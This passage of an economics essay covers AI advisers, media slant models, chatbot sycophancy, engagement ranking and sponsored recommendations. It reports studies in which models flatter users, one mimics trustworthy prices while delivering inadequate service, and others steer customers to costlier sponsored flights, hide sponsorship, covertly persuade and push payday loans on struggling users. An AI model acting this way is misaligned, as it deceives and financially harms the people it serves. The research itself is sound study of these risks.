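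Sellers also differed from one another much more than copies of GPT-5.1 did. With no rules and no competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and about as many always provided the minor one. The student buyers also reacted more strongly to bad treatment. In the markets without liability or competition, 57% of buyers whose problem a seller had just solved bought again in the next round, compared with 32% of those whose problem the seller had failed to solve.

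Liability is often hard to enforce outside a laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may be unable to tell whether a treatment worked, since patients can hardly prove they are still in pain. Much AI advice has the same problem. A user who loses money after following a chatbot's investment advice cannot easily show that the advice was bad rather than unlucky.

### When buyers can read the AI's objective

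A language model's owner can show customers the objective written in its prompt, which is not possible with a human expert. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei tested whether this helps, using a one-shot version of the same game with human buyers. About 300 people played experts and could delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. In one condition, Claude always maximised the expert's payoff. In the other, experts chose among the objectives that Erlei and Meub later used. All 610 buyers saw whether an expert had delegated, but only some could also read the objective.

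Most experts delegated. When they could choose the objective, a small majority of those who delegated picked one that took the buyer's payoff into account. With no rules, their choice had little effect when the objective was hidden from buyers. Markets did much better when buyers could read the objective.

| Claude's objective | Could buyers read it? | Share of possible income achieved | Average buyer income | Average expert income |
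|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's payoff | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's payoff | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosing the experts' objectives changed which ones competition rewarded. Claude charged 3 and 5 when it maximised the expert's payoff and 4 and 8 when it maximised the total payoff. Among buyers who saw only the prices, 53% chose the selfish version, which was cheaper but fraudulent, and 20% chose the more honest total-payoff version. When buyers could read the objectives, the selfish version's share fell to 11% and the other's rose to 58%.

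If customers can read and believe a deployer's honesty instruction, the deployer can compete by keeping it. Disclosure helped almost as much under verifiability, raising the share of possible income from 52% to 72% when experts chose the objective. Under liability, it made no significant difference because buyers already knew that the expert had to solve their problem.

Erlei did not tell the experts that buyers might read the objective they chose for Claude, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to disclosure but not which objectives experts would choose if they expected it. With no rules, experts earned most when Claude was always selfish and buyers couldn't tell, which gives them a reason to resist disclosure. Under verifiability, though, they earned most when they chose the objective and buyers could read it, averaging 1.5, compared with 0.9 when Claude was always selfish and the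 objective was hidden.

Another of Erlei's experiments shows why buyers might need to see more than prices. He gave a self-interested Claude 300 records of how human buyers had responded to human experts' prices. Under verifiability, Claude then charged 4 and 8, prices with equal markups, and 67% of human buyers approached it, about the same share as for human experts. Claude gave all of them the minor treatment. It had learned to set prices that people trust, but it did not provide the honest service those prices should signal.

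A written objective can also mislead buyers. In Erlei's simulations with AI buyers, a Claude told to maximise the total payoff overcharged in 92% of cases under liability, because overcharging moves money between the players without changing the total. An objective can therefore give buyers reason to expect that the expert will fix the problem, but not that the bill will be accurate.

Buyers would also need to know that the disclosed objective is the one the model received. Erlei warns that without enforcement, every expert would claim to care about the customer, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim. Even disclosing the real prompt helps only if the model follows it. Claude largely did what its objective implied, but it had only one. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace had both an honesty rule and pressure to outsell their rivals, and most of the claims they added were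 false. A shopper who could read only the honesty rule would have trusted them too much.

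## Do rivals supply the truth or what people want to hear?

The buyers in Erlei's markets mostly chose honest service once they could recognise it, but people who read the news or ask for advice may prefer to hear that they are right. Economists have studied this problem in newspapers and television. Some of their models predict that competition makes reporting more accurate and others do not, largely because the models assume different reasons why outlets depart from the truth.

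Slant is the gap between what a source reports and what it knows, when the source chooses that gap to suit an audience or an owner. It doesn't require a false statement. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, imagine two newspapers that cover a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without printing anything untrue. One runs a headline about recession fears, gives the new rate without the old one, and quotes a gloomy economist. The other announces a turnaround, mentions a rise of just 0.2 points without giving the level, and quotes a cheerful strategist.

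### Readers who enjoy agreement

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a newspaper receives data $d$ about something such as the state of the economy and reports $n = d + s$, where $s$ is the slant. A reader who believes the figure should be $b$ and pays a price $P$ gets

$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \varphi (n - b)^2 - P.$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the basic value of reading the news, $\chi$ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and $\varphi$ how much they dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. If $\varphi$ is zero, readers want only accuracy, and both a monopolist and competing newspapers provide it.

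When $\varphi$ is positive, a monopolist whose readers all share one belief can charge most by making the two losses together as small as possible. Setting the derivative of $\chi s^2 + \varphi(d + s - b)^2$ with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$s^* = \frac{\varphi}{\chi + \varphi}(b - d).$$

The newspaper moves its report a fixed fraction of the way from the data towards what its readers believe. If readers dislike slant as much as being contradicted, it goes halfway.

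Adding a second newspaper doesn't reduce this slant. A more accurate rival would please readers less, so both newspapers choose the same slant and compete by cutting prices. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on topics where a country's readers mostly agree, such as the intentions of an unpopular foreign government.

Competition can make slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose that readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A monopolist aims at the middle, but two competing newspapers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, which is more extreme than any reader. Moving apart lets both newspapers charge more, because they have less need to cut prices to win the same readers, but it also loses some readers in the middle. In this example, the two effects balance at −1.5 and 1.5. A single owner of both newspapers would still cater to both sides, but would have no reason to go beyond the most extreme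 readers.

The table shows what the newspapers print when the data come in at 0.4. In this example, $\chi$ and $\varphi$ are both 1, reading the news is worth 6, and the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Readers | Newspapers | Price | Report | Average squared slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want only accuracy | One | 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Want only accuracy | Two | 0 | 0.4 from both | 0 |
| All believe 1 | One | 5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
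| All believe 1 | Two | 0 | 0.7 from both | 0.50 |
| Believe anything from −1 to 1 | One | 4.50 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Believe anything from −1 to 1 | Two | 3 | −0.55 and 0.95 | 0.81 |

Competition lowers the price in every case, but it never makes an individual newspaper more accurate. When readers are divided, it cuts the price by a third and more than triples the average squared slant.

A reader who buys both newspapers can still recover the truth, because Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out and never by making them up. If one newspaper omits the good news and the other omits the bad, the two together contain everything. But the reader has to compare the facts, because averaging the two conclusions in the example gives 0.2, which is no better than the monopolist's report.

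Cross-checking helps much less when both newspapers lean the same way, because the more slanted one adds nothing to what the other reports. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. Two newspapers with opposite audiences together provide a complete record, though most readers see only half of it.

### Sources that want to look accurate

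Readers who want only the truth can also end up with slanted news. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed this in a 2006 model of reputation, in which readers don't know how good a source is and judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible.

Suppose that an audience thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. Half of all sources always know the truth, and the other half have evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If every source reports honestly, the well-informed sources will confirm the claim 70% of the time and the others 62% of the time. A confirmation is therefore slight evidence that a source is well informed, and it raises the audience's estimate of that from 50% to 53%. A denial lowers the estimate to 44%.

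A less well-informed source may have evidence that contradicts the claim. Given the audience's initial belief, that evidence has a 63% chance of being right. But if nobody will ever learn the truth, the source protects its reputation by confirming the claim anyway.

If the audience later learns the truth, its estimate of the chance that a source is well informed rises to 56% if the source was right and falls to zero if it was wrong, because well-informed sources never make mistakes. With these numbers, a source that wants the best reputation should report its evidence honestly if the truth comes out more than about 38% of the time.

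Independent rivals reduce slant in this model because an outlet that slants a story risks having a competitor show that it was wrong, as happened to CBS after its report on George W. Bush's military service.

The two models make opposite predictions about competition because their readers want different things. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers enjoy agreement with their beliefs for its own sake, so they have no reason to leave a newspaper that turns out to be wrong. In the reputation model, readers treat agreement as a sign of accuracy and stop relying on it once they have better evidence. A chatbot that helps with programming is closer to the reputation model, because the user soon finds out whether the code runs. Someone who asks whether they were right to argue with their sister may never get feedback like that, and may not want it.

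### Slant from owners, journalists and governments

Some slant comes from people who want the public to believe something, whether or not the public wants to hear it. Competition often works better against this kind of slant, because a rival can attract readers by printing what another outlet leaves out.

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model a government that pays news outlets to suppress a scandal. If even one outlet publishes, every voter learns of it, so the government has to silence them all. When the others stay quiet, an outlet that publishes gets the whole audience, worth $a$, so each outlet demands the full profit of a monopolist in return for its silence. If delivering one unit of benefit to an outlet costs the government $\tau$, silencing $n$ outlets costs $n\tau a$. A government that gains $r$ by staying in power can afford this only if

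$$n\tau a < r.$$

If $r$ is 45, $a$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 1, the government can silence four outlets but not five. Having more outlets protects the public here, even though the outlets are identical and care only about money. The parameter $\tau$ also matters, because a government can more easily reward a newspaper whose owner has other businesses that depend on public policy.

Besley and Prat cite records kept by Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

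Media owners may also have political aims. In the model in *Media Mergers and Media Bias with Rational Consumers* (Anderson and McLaren, 2009), owners withhold news that would hurt their cause. Readers know the owner's politics but not how much information the newsroom has, so they cannot tell when the owner is withholding something. Competition can solve this problem, but only if the owners don't merge.

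*Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) explains why competition may fail to remove slant that comes from journalists. In its model, journalists build their careers on striking stories, for instance about a food hazard, and will accept lower pay from an employer who lets them exaggerate. Readers trust such a newspaper less and pay less for it, but the savings on wages can outweigh the lost revenue.

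In one of Baron's numerical examples, two newspapers compete. The more biased one lets its journalists report a hazard in 42% of cases where they have found no evidence of one, compared with 23% at its rival. It charges 2.08 for a subscription while its rival charges 5.24, but it pays its journalists 4.59 less. It has about three times as many subscribers and makes a higher profit. Baron also finds that bias can be greater with competition than with a monopoly. If accuracy is expensive, a company deploying a language model could similarly skip the checking, charge less, and still make more money than a careful competitor.

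### What American newspapers did

The causes of slant differ across these models, and Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, studied 433 American daily newspapers to find out which mattered most. They first searched the 2005 record of congressional debates for phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then measured whether each newspaper's news coverage sounded more Republican or more Democratic.

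Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in newspapers' slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant, and owners' political donations were unrelated to slant. Even among newspapers with the same owner, the ones in more Republican areas sounded more Republican. On average, slant was close to the level that Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated would earn the most profit.

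Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of the reverse. They used church attendance, which local newspapers are unlikely to affect, to predict each area's politics, and the predicted politics still correlated with newspapers' slant.

The results support Mullainathan and Shleifer's assumption that readers want like-minded news and that newspapers supply it. But they don't measure the effect of competition, because Gentzkow and Shapiro treated each newspaper as a local monopolist when they estimated its most profitable slant. Even a newspaper with no close rival had reason to please its readers, just as a company with no rivals has reason to write persuasive pitches. The index also compares newspapers with one another, not with the truth, so a newspaper in the middle of the index could still be wrong.

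### Chatbots that agree with their users

In a chatbot, slant towards the audience is sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on requests for personal advice, and concluded that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The version in the journal *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 49%.

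One of the tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer had, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. That figure shows how often they disagreed with Reddit's voters, who may sometimes have been too harsh. Other cases are harder to defend. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

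Two experiments in the 2025 version, with 1,604 participants in total, tested how sycophancy affects people. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. People who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

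Cheng and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again than people who used a less sycophantic one. They infer that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. The ratings support that inference only indirectly, because each person used one chatbot rather than choosing between two. Still, if people choose chatbots the way they rated these, a company that made its chatbot more candid would risk losing customers to one that didn't.

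Users may also fail to notice what the agreement costs them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. Suppose a user has seen data $d_0$, settles on a hypothesis, and tells the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ that it has picked to fit that hypothesis, and the user treats it as independent evidence. If users settle on hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, their average belief in any hypothesis $h$ doesn't change:

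$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

Users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each becomes more confident because they keep seeing examples that fit their own hypothesis.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, but can reject the guess after seeing 2, 8, 14. Among participants who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot showed random sets of even numbers. More people dropped out of the random condition than out of the others, which could have inflated its success rate but probably doesn't explain the whole fivefold difference.

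The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. This is a problem for the reputation model, because people who feel surer and never see contrary evidence have no reason to lower their opinion of the chatbot.

### When user feedback changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 publicly showed how users' approval can shape a model. The new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

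In the explanation it published that May, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

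Much like El and Zou's simulated audience, the thumbs-up button made answers more likely if people liked them. This didn't require a rival, since the ratings came from OpenAI's own users. Competition may have made the company more eager to please them, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish this.

The withdrawal is evidence on the other side. Users who liked individual answers objected to the overall result, and many shared examples online. A person's rating of one flattering answer can differ from their opinion after a week of them. Mullainathan and Shleifer similarly assume that newspaper readers like having their beliefs confirmed but dislike blatant slant, at least in the long run.

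### Do users want ever more flattery?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice changes what people do, and whether the market is likely to make chatbots more sycophantic. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what to predict for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

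The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 decisions and widened significantly in only one.

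Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's answers contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In decisions with a correct answer, talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Other decisions, such as how much to give away, have no correct answer, so nobody can say whether people chose better. They may have moved towards whatever the chatbot tended to suggest, which would narrow the gap without improving their choices.

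The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely than the less sycophantic one to raise an argument that supported the user, and it narrowed the gap between people less. But it didn't push them further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more candid one but had no group without a chatbot. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than a candid one but still better than none. The subject also matters, because people describing their own quarrel give the chatbot only one side of the story, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants faced problems that the chatbot could assess directly.

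Conlon and Schwardmann then examined supply by sending 60 standard opening messages, one for each of the two leanings in each of the 30 decisions, to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. The version with extra sycophancy was far more sycophantic than any of the 54.

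On the demand side, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that was weaker. They didn't seek out AI advice for the decisions where it was most polarising. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did.

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots with a typical level of sycophancy to much less sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people also preferred a typical level to a much higher one. Both results make sense if users like a moderate amount, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's utility function, where the reader's preferred report lies between the data and the reader's belief. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level users like best. But they didn't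 offer participants a more candid chatbot, so their experiment alone can't show that users would reject one.

If most users share this taste, Mullainathan and Shleifer's model predicts that competing companies will all supply a similar, moderate amount of flattery, as would a monopolist. The survey of 54 models fits that prediction, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the companies train their models in similar ways. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect competition for subscribers either to make chatbots steadily more sycophantic or to remove their existing sycophancy. Companies that earn money from advertising or from the time users spend may have different incentives.

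### A different answer for every user

A chatbot can please each user separately, while a newspaper prints the same stories for all its readers and must decide which of them to please. In the numerical example, when the data value is 0.4, a chatbot that tailored its reports would give −0.3 to a user who believed −1 and 0.7 to a user who believed 1.

The average squared slant across all users would be 0.33 with a chatbot that tailors its answers, compared with 0.25 for a single newspaper, which can only aim at the middle, and 0.81 for two competing newspapers. A chatbot that can suit everyone has no reason to exaggerate, because it gains nothing by positioning itself at an extreme. Each user is also like a market in which all readers agree, so a second chatbot would lower the price without changing the slant.

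Users lose the benefit of consulting more than one source when each source tailors its answer to them. Someone who reads a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper learns from each the facts that the other leaves out. If two chatbots both work out that a user believes 1, both will report 0.7 and may omit the same facts. The user could then mistake their agreement for confirmation. Mullainathan and Shleifer's hopeful result, that a reader can piece together the whole truth from several sources when audiences are divided, depends on those sources having different slants.

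A careful user can get around this by also suggesting the opposite answer. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree whether someone suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. Agreement with both would reveal the problem, provided the chatbot doesn't already know which answer the user prefers.

Privacy also makes it harder for rivals to correct each other. Bloggers could examine CBS's documents because CBS had broadcast its report, but a competitor cannot see what a chatbot told one person. The protection against a captured press that Besley and Prat describe depends on a single honest outlet informing all voters, whereas a candid chatbot informs only the people who ask it.

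Outsiders can still test chatbots by sending standard questions, as Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann did. Those tests show how a model answers a stranger, but not how it answers someone whose opinions it has stored over months of conversation. The GPT-4o update was relatively easy to catch because it changed the chatbot for many people at once, and they could compare their answers. If a chatbot flattered each user about something different, people would have more trouble recognising that they shared a complaint.

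## What changes when revenue comes from attention or advertising?

Subscribers who get bad advice from a chatbot can cancel before the next payment, but a website that charges advertisers for clicks earns its money before the person clicking knows whether the page was worth reading. With advertising, a third party can also pay for the recommendations that customers rely on. An airline might pay a booking site to promote its flights, much as companies pay for the credit ratings that investors use.

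Payment for attention rewards whatever attracts it, good or bad. An adviser who is paid for a recommendation has a reason to pass over the best option, even if the customer reads carefully.

### Competing for clicks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for engagement, meaning measured attention such as clicks, likes or time spent. Each creator decides how much quality $q$ to put into a piece of content and how many tricks $g$, such as sensational headlines. In their simplest example, quality and tricks both raise engagement, but users like only quality:

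$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{user's benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha.$$

Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks and $\alpha$ is the value of content that took no effort. A unit of quality costs the creator 1, and a unit of tricks costs $\gamma$, which is less than 1. Users refuse any content that would give them a negative benefit. The platform shows the remaining piece with the highest engagement, and that piece's creator earns 1.

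Adding tricks to hold attention takes less effort than improving content, so creators add them until the user is about to leave. To add more, they must improve the content enough to keep the user, so the best content also contains the most tricks.

Suppose there are two creators, $t$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, and tricks are free. A creator who invests $q$ can then add $q + 1$ of tricks. In equilibrium, each creator picks $q$ at random between 0 and 1, because a rival could easily beat a predictable choice. If one picks 0.3 and the other 0.6, their engagement scores are 1.6 and 2.2. The platform shows the second piece, which gives the user $0.6 - 1.6 + 1 = 0$, the same as the first piece would have given.

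The table gives the average result for this example under three rules the platform could use.

| The platform shows | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging piece | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| The highest-quality piece | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| A piece at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that users do better when a platform chooses content at random than when it ranks by engagement, even though random choice gives creators no reason to make an effort. This holds whenever all users have the same tolerance for tricks and effortless content has some value to them. If effortless content has no value, users get no value under either system. When users differ in tolerance, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for them than random choice. It can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators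 who each target a small part of the audience have little reason to invest in quality.

One surprising result is that making tricks more expensive lowers the quality of what users see, because creators spend on tricks what they might have spent on quality. When tricks cost 0.5 in the example, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make tricks cheaper. But quality alone is a poor guide to how well users are doing. In the example, their average benefit rises slightly when tricks cost more, from zero to about 0.08, because creators sometimes use fewer tricks than users would tolerate.

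Creators in this model use tricks because they compete with each other. A creator with no rivals would earn 1 with or without tricks. If the platform instead paid for each unit of engagement, a lone creator would also use tricks, as long as they brought in more than they cost.

Competition between platforms could have the opposite effect. Users who get no benefit from one platform would move to another that ranked by quality, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that ranking by engagement may not retain users in the long run. But the users in their model can judge quality and tricks before deciding whether to read, whereas a reader cannot spot an invented figure like those in the social-media posts El and Zou studied, so a false post could leave its readers worse off than reading nothing.

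The evidence from real platforms is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the feeds that Twitter ranked by engagement. They treat anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality, so they take this as support for their prediction that tricks and quality go together. But anger may attract likes by itself, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about quality.

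### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

A company can also sell influence over the answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when their instructions favour a sponsor over the user. They classified conflicts of interest using advertising regulation and ideas from linguistics about what people expect from a cooperative speaker. In their tests, an assistant could serve the sponsor by:

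- recommending a more expensive sponsored product
- bringing up a sponsored product when the user has asked for a different one
- describing the sponsored product more favourably, or making false claims about it
- leaving out its price or the fact that it is sponsored
- promoting a paid service for a task the assistant can do itself
- promoting a product likely to harm the user.

In the main tests, the model worked for a flight-booking website. One version of its instructions included the line "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". In another, it was asked to prioritise displaying sponsors' flights, and in a third it was told that company guidelines recommended favouring them. None of the three included a request to be truthful, so the tests show how models treat users when a deployer favours a sponsor, but not whether they would break an honesty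 instruction to favour that sponsor.

In the first test, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai and the model had to suggest one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost between 1,200 and 1,500, and the other between 500 and 699. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. Wu and colleagues call that flight "almost twice as expensive", but at these prices it would cost more than twice as much on average.

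The prompt also mentioned the customer's circumstances. For customers who had low-paid jobs or heavy family responsibilities, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 80% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro never. Asking models to reason before answering lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations for these customers by 9 percentage points on average, but raised it by 17.5 points for surgeons, lawyers and other well-off customers. The models' reasoning may have treated the extra cost as unimportant to a rich customer.

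To see what models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth $w$ and the website's commission rate $r$. They then modelled the probability $P$ of recommending the sponsored flight as

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + k\,r c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the price of the sponsored flight and $c_n$ the price of the other one. A high $b$ means that the model responds to the cost to the customer, and a high $k$ that it responds to the company's commission. After rescaling to make the two comparable, $b$ was 2.57 and $k$ was 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.1 with reasoning had 0.81 and 0.35. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. Some of them already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate.

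Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsor less, but often didn't stop entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often more than 90% of the time. A deployer who adds such a sentence without testing the result could make the advice worse.

### Which of these behaviours are deceptive?

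In the second test, the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned the sponsored one anyway. The table shows results for four models with reasoning. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for less well-off customers and the second is for well-off customers. The columns on framing and sponsorship count only the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight.

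| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Hid the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93%, 97% | 38%, 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94%, 93% | 18%, 43% | 84%, 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66%, 93% | 3%, 34% | 74%, 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56%, 69% | 0% | 100% |

The figures for how often Claude mentioned the sponsored flight are uncertain, because Wu and colleagues give 28% and 50% elsewhere in the paper.

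The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's responses, so every model would have scored perfectly in a study that counted only false claims.

Hiding the price or the sponsorship can still deceive customers. A customer who doesn't know a suggestion is sponsored may take it for impartial advice and pay more as a result, which fits the functional definition of deception. Wu and colleagues suggest that hiding sponsorship may also break US rules on deceptive practices. The four models in the table each hid the price at most 1% of the time, but some older and open models hid it often, including GPT-3.5 in 92% of cases and Qwen 3 Next in 24%.

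Favourable descriptions are harder to judge because even an unbiased model might sometimes describe the sponsored flight more favourably. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so this should happen at most half the time, and less often given the sponsored flight's price. Grok's descriptions were clearly biased, but GPT-5.1's might not have been. Claude never described the sponsored flight more favourably, so hiding the sponsorship probably misled its customers less than it would have misled Grok's.

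A model that mentions an expensive flight and states its price and sponsor favours the sponsor without deceiving anyone, though it wastes some of the customer's time. The same is true of a model that solves a maths problem and then recommends a sponsored study service. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a service in 47% of responses, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did.

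Recommending the expensive flight, as in the first test, is deceptive if the customer believes the assistant has chosen the best flight for them. But in the version without reasoning, the prompt told models to add nothing to their answer, so they couldn't disclose the sponsorship without disobeying it.

The most harmful behaviour involved payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. The model's instructions were to promote two such lenders only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users were short of money for things like rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at most 1% of the time, while the other nine models tested did so more than 60% of the time. Recommending these lenders to such users is bad advice even if everything the model says about the loan is true.

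### Whether users notice

The tests above used simulated customers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with real people. The 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected if sponsorship had no effect. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did.

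Most people didn't notice the steering. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% detected it. Labelling books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others on average. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice, but not how much people lose by it.

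Users can protect themselves if they know what to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up Wu and colleagues' work by adding a short request for a comparison table to the user's message. It reports that this made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer among open models and eliminated them for the two OpenAI models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side, but it can't help users who don't suspect that they need one.

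It may also fail if the bias enters before the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that chooses its questions to favor a sponsor. Suppose the sponsor's laptop has the best battery but is heavy. The assistant asks how much battery life matters and never asks about weight. A second program, which has no information about the sponsor, can then recommend that laptop based on the customer's answers. Neither program has said anything false, but a customer who cares most about weight gets the wrong laptop. The paper tests this with simulated shoppers, which shows that the method can work but doesn't show that any company uses it.

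### When several sponsors pay the adviser

Financial advisers and doctors faced this conflict long before chatbots did. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) model suppliers that pay commissions to compete for an adviser's recommendation. They find that policies meant to protect customers can backfire.

A simple example shows why. An adviser must recommend product A or product B, and believes that A suits the customer with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. The adviser gains $s$ from recommending the right product, for instance through repeat business, and receives a commission of $f_A$ or $f_B$. Recommending A pays better when

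$$ps + f_A > (1-p)s + f_B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{f_A - f_B}{2s}.$$

If $s$ is 100 and the commissions are equal, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If A pays 60 more than B, the adviser recommends A whenever it has more than a 20% chance of suiting the customer. Competition between sponsors can remove this bias, but only if B earns enough on each sale to match A's commission, which a cheap airline might not.

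Some bias towards A can be useful. Suppose the right product is worth 100 to the customer, the wrong one is worth nothing, and A costs 20 less to supply. Recommending A then creates the most total value whenever $p$ is above 40%. If both products sell at the same price and each supplier gives up its whole profit to win the recommendation, A's supplier will pay 20 more, and the adviser will use the same 40% threshold. In *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an article in Kellogg Insight, from Northwestern University's business school, Ottaviani says more generally that competition through commissions "adds efficiency".

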